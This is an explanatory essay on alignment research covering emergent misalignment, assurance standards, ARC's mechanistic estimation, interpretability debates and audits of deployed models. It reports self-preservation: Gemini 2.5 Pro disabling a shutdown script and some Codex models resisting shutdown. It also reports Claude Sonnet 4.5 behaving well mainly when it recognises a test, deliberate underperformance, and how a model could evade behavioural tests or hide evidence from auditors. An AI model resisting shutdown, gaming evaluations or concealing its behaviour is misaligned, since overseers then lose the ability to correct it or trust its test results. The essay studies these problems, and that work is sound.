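The idea of a familiar character also predicts that harmless data can change who the model seems to be. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes a case in which training on outdated bird names shifted a model's apparent identity. There is also some evidence that the original model influences where misalignment appears. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could partly predict, from a model's activations before fine-tuning, which questions it would answer worse afterward. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the explanations make competing predictions, but researchers have tested each on different models and data, so nobody can yet compare them fairly.

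### Easier or harder

Wang and colleagues found some of this encouraging, because the autoencoder quickly led them to the relevant features and a little good data reversed the damage. They stress that the same approach may not work for other kinds of misalignment. When they repaired a model with good health advice instead of secure code, it remained more likely to write insecure code. They also worry that future models whose mistakes people cannot detect could earn rewards for bad work and become worse in other ways too.

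Belrose expects AI systems to be much more aligned than people are, because developers have far more control over what they learn. If goals are patterns that a model picks up from its data, as Belrose and Pope argue, developers can largely predict them by reading the data. Emergent misalignment is a problem for this view, since someone who read 6,000 pieces of bad advice about cars would hardly expect a model trained on them to suggest robbing a bank. The earlier training text included villains, but developers would still need to know which of its many characters the model will imitate, and Belrose and Pope list a similar question as open. The results in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) are a bigger problem. Training a model on lists of numbers written by a misaligned model could make it misaligned too, even after researchers removed numbers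 with bad associations, such as 666.

Results like these give Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who had already argued that safety training makes only shallow changes, a reason to think alignment is hard without a theory of how data shapes a network. They support Hubinger's argument less strongly, because the misaligned models were openly malicious instead of pretending to be good, and their aims came from familiar kinds of fiction, not from a random choice among all possible goals. The quick repair also casts some doubt on the premise that the intended goal takes a lot of information to specify. If a model has already learned the character of a helpful assistant in earlier training, a few examples may be enough to select it. But they select whatever the model has learned to associate with that character, which might differ from what its developers want in situations they never tested.

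## Alignment: checking a finished model

As long as nobody can predict what training will produce, developers have to examine each model after they have trained it. Suppose a bank wants a model to make payments for its customers, but only to accounts that the customer has approved. The bank could ask for any of three kinds of assurance:

| Standard | What the bank would know | Evidence it needs |
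|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | No message of any kind will make the model pay an unapproved account | A proof or bound that covers every input |
| Audit | Experts looked for particular faults, such as a secret phrase that unlocks payments, and found none | The model's internals, its training data and its answers |
| Behavioural test | The model made no forbidden payment in 10,000 sample requests | The answers alone |

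The behavioural test is the cheapest, and its limits follow from simple statistics. If the model fails on a share p of requests, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate p is above about 0.03%, the chance of passing all 10,000 tests is below 5%. A clean result is therefore good evidence that p is lower than that. But a bank with ten million requests a day could still make up to 3,000 forbidden payments a day. The calculation also covers only requests like those in the test, and a thief would try different ones.

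An experiment covers only the inputs that someone tried, so a guarantee needs the kind of mathematics that learning theorists do. But most of their results concern averages, and learning mechanics deliberately leaves out the details of individual networks. Interpretability researchers are in the best position to audit a model, because a secret phrase that changes its behaviour may leave traces in the weights before anyone types it. Cognitive scientists have the most experience with behavioural tests, and auditors can use their methods too.

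### Worst-case guarantees

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) hope to get guarantees from renormalisation, a method physicists use to describe one system at different scales. Renormalisation first averages over details finer than some resolution (coarse-graining), then adjusts the units to make the coarser description comparable with the original (rescaling).

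Suppose a sensor takes many independent readings, each with a constant bias of 0.1 and random noise of size 1. The noise is lopsided, with a skewness of 1. Coarse-graining replaces every 100 readings with their sum, and rescaling divides the sum by 10 so that the noise has size 1 again. The bias grows to 1, while the skewness shrinks to 0.1. After a second round, the bias is 10 and the skewness is 0.01. Physicists call a quantity that grows under this procedure relevant and one that shrinks irrelevant. Anyone studying the large scale can ignore the skewness and calculate how small the resulting error is.

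Greenspan and colleagues want to do the same for networks. Researchers would find the scales at which a network organises information, keep the features that matter at a chosen scale, and calculate an upper limit on how much the discarded detail could change the network's behaviour. Existing tools already have a rough scale. For example, a sparse autoencoder with a longer list of features may split "scientist" into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, but it gives no such limit for the detail that the shorter list leaves out.

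This research agenda has not yet produced a guarantee for a language model. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that networks strictly fit the physics, and they would accept diagnostics where guarantees are impossible. They point out that physicists know what distance means in a magnet, but it is unclear which parts of a network count as close together. A bad definition of distance could make the simplified description harder to understand.

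The skewness fades because the readings are independent, which may not hold for inputs an attacker chooses. One hundred effects of size 0.01 add up to about 0.1 if their signs are random, but to 1 if the attacker finds an input that aligns them. A worst-case guarantee would have to cover such inputs too.

### Predicting a network without running it

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, is trying to calculate from a network's weights how often the network will behave in a given way. Its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a use for this. Developers would build a "catastrophe detector", a program that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. They would then search for the kinds of input most likely to cause catastrophes, and train the model to make them rarer. This requires estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and random sampling is hopeless when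 that probability is very small.

Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If someone can establish from the structure of the network that the conditions are independent, the probability is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million samples. Observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

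The centre's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. With N random inputs, sampling estimates a network's average output with an expected squared error of

variance of the output / N

The principle is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network, that lets an algorithm do at least as well in about the same time. The algorithm has to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term the centre has not fully defined but which roughly means that the algorithm deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

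Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs and outputs 1 on each of the hundred that someone tries, while its known structure otherwise suggests an average output of 0. Sampling gives an estimated average of 1, whereas a mechanistic algorithm gives 100/2ⁿ because nothing in its explanation implies that the other inputs are similar. The mechanistic estimate is useful for safety, though it looks perverse, because a model that behaves well whenever someone tests it would mislead sampling but not the mechanistic algorithm. The centre's Jacob Hilton presented this principle in the talk *Low probability estimation*, and it could also serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

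For a single neuron the calculation is easy. If its input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it turns negative inputs into zero, its average output is

1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

Sampling needs about 340,000 inputs to estimate this to within roughly 0.001. For larger networks, the centre's algorithm passes averages, variances and more complicated correlations from each layer to the next.

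In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported that its estimation algorithm beats sampling for wide networks with random weights. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare outputs. With about as much arithmetic as N samples take, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. It often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not tried to optimize the code.

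The method does not yet work for trained networks. In a wide random network, the activations stay close to a normal distribution, and the algorithm tracks the simplest deviations from it. Training can make particular complicated deviations important, and the algorithm would have to identify them. The centre hopes to build its explanations during training by keeping a record of these deviations and updating it at every step. According to the blogger jamesrahenry, the centre has also offered more than $150,000 in prizes for better ways to predict networks from their weights.

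In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) explains why he came back to lead the centre. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he wants a different method ready by then. The plan relies on two assumptions. The first, which he thinks very likely, is that everything a network does has a good explanation. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He estimates a 10% chance of reaching the centre's most ambitious goals in time. In the comments, he adds that the centre cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks by its own standard.

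Success would not necessarily reveal what a model is thinking. Christiano gave the example of a chess program that plays badly on purpose in some games. The algorithm would predict fewer wins in those games without identifying that the program was not trying. Similarly, an estimate of how likely an investigation is to find something terribly wrong would be misleading if the model could hide the evidence from the investigators.

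One commenter objected that alignment depends on what people want and on the circumstances as well as on the model, so nothing in the weights determines which differences matter. On this view, the catastrophe detector takes for granted the hard part, which is deciding which differences matter. The centre accepts that a model smarter than the detector might fool it. The commenter's objection seems right about alignment in general but weaker for narrow questions, since a bank can easily check whether an account was on the approved list.

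Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate would fall slightly short of a guarantee, because it averages over a chosen range of inputs. A model with a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸ on ordinary requests would almost never fail on them, but there could still be one sentence that always makes it fail. The centre's plan therefore includes a search for the worst inputs.

### How much an auditor has to understand

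Many interpretability researchers used to hope that they could reverse-engineer whole networks, and some still do. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI compares this with debugging software. A programmer can print a few values and guess what went wrong, or use a debugger to see everything at once and discover several mistaken assumptions. Gao thinks full understanding matters most when competing explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model may be scheming. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

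Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped treating this as its main goal, partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether autoencoders help detect harmful requests to the model Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on new datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's rules. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as those asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous request.

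The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. No single autoencoder feature could separate harmful from harmless prompts even in the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. The team had expected them to do better, because using only a few readable features should leave less room for accidental patterns.

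In a further test, the autoencoders appeared to lose information. When the researchers trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, the score on new prompts fell by 0.048. Training the autoencoder further on conversations reduced this drop to 0.039 and closed about half the gap between the feature probes and the ordinary probe. This fits the result of Korznikov and colleagues, whose autoencoders missed most of the known features in artificial data.

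The autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in the training data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. Smith and colleagues corrected this, which also benefited the linear probe that then performed best. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods were about as good at discovering such flaws. Harmful intent may also be a poor test, since it depends on what the data's labelers consider harmful and may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts.

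Google DeepMind gave other reasons for the change of direction it announced in December 2025. It said that networks partly compensate for removed components, and that important behaviour now often develops over long chains of reasoning and many uses of tools, which most interpretability methods handle badly. The team recommends starting from a safety problem and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes or reading the model's written reasoning. It says ambitious work should be one bet among several.

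A commenter objected that nobody could have predicted what Newton's mechanics or Darwin's theory would be useful for, let alone within ten years. Four days after the announcement, Gao replied that researchers doing ambitious work can also measure their progress. They can simulate features from written explanations, as Tigges and colleagues later did with neurons, or test whether a proposed circuit works on its own. He admits that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures, so the field has to use weaker ones.

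He sees progress on those. A well-known 2022 circuit for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But these are in small models that the team trains from scratch to have few connections, and it has not yet shown that the method works for existing models.

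Another commenter called full understanding unattainable, saying that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could change the answer. The commenter added that if Gao settles for less than certainty, it is unclear how his aim differs from the pragmatic one. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much assurance one wants. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team in July 2025, wrote that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people muddle through if they combine it with other methods. That would be very useful for an audit but far from a guarantee.

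### An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

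The researchers calculated the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not do better. The researchers did not know how the model recognised tests or how this affected its choices. This is good evidence for the pragmatic view that partial understanding can improve an audit.

The meaning of the 8% is less certain. Google DeepMind notes that the direction might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused bad behaviour that would never occur in normal use. The team does not think this happened. Still, several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it misbehave more, so the result depends on which direction the researchers chose. The safest conclusion is that the original 0% was not a reliable measure of how the model would behave outside tests, which Anthropic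 could not have learned from the score alone.

### Tests that a model may recognise

If a model can recognise tests, failing one is stronger evidence than passing one. A failure shows that the model can behave that way, whether or not it thought it was being tested. A pass may only show how it behaves when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of real situations, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in them. It will fail 0.08% of tests, so a thousand tests will reveal fewer than one failure on average. Running more tests of the same kind will give a more precise estimate of the 0.08% rate, but won't reveal the 8% rate.

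Tests can still set a lower limit on what a model can do, and show how it behaves when its input suggests it may be observed. To learn more, developers need tests that a model can't easily tell from normal use. These are difficult to make, partly because models can detect text written by other language models, which rules out most of the easy methods.

Behavioural experiments can also explain a failure. The DeepMind team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems in a set-up where it learned that it would be shut down before finishing. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two instructions it could not both follow. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. Much as psychologists would, they had changed one thing and predicted the result, without examining the model's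 activations. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

### Explanatory optimism

How far interpretability can go also depends on whether people can understand what networks have learned. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it.

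Their argument starts from the requirement that a faithful explanation match a network's intermediate steps as well as predict its outputs. A description of the Clock, for example, would not be a faithful explanation of a Pizza network. In a sense, the full list of a network's calculations is always a faithful explanation, but the difficulty is finding one that a person can follow. A shorter explanation isn't necessarily easier to understand, just as a compressed computer file is no easier to read than the original. If no understandable explanation exists, researchers could not explain the network even with perfect access to it and flawless experiments.

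The principle applies to networks that generalise, because they must have found some regularity in their data, and a regularity can be described more briefly than the data. A network that has memorised random labels may contain nothing to explain beyond the list of labels.

The Alignment Research Center does not need the principle, since an algorithm would read its explanations. It expects most networks to be far too complex for people to understand fully. Goodfire is more hopeful. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things, because researchers can observe everything and repeat any experiment. It also reports that researchers can recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. The essay estimates that fewer than 150 people worldwide work on interpretability full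 time, so slow progress so far may not mean much. It concedes that success is not guaranteed.

Most of the successes, including the waves in modular addition and the tree of life, involve structure that people already knew about. If Nick Cammarata's disputed claims about readable neurons are correct, they would support optimism about understanding the parts of a network. But Othello-GPT shows that this can be far from understanding the whole, because researchers can read each of its local rules but there are hundreds of them. The DeepMind team suspects that large models are similar, with some clear structure that drives their main behaviour and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance.

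A better test is whether people can use a network to learn something nobody knew before. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and others tried this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays far better than any human. They searched its activations for concepts that appeared in its games but not in human games, and kept those that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then all did better on new positions.

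This is encouraging, because the concepts were new even to some of the best players in the world. But four players is a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers also selected teachable concepts, so the experiment cannot show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. And the grandmasters learned to choose better moves, which is different from knowing how AlphaZero calculates them.

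In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) have since proposed that language models do the teaching themselves, in conversations where the model tracks what its user understands and adapts its explanations. This might help people understand more of a network. It is less suitable for checking a model that may be deceptive, because the explanation comes from the model being checked. A grandmaster can test a chess idea by playing it, but an auditor would need separate evidence that the model's account of itself is true.
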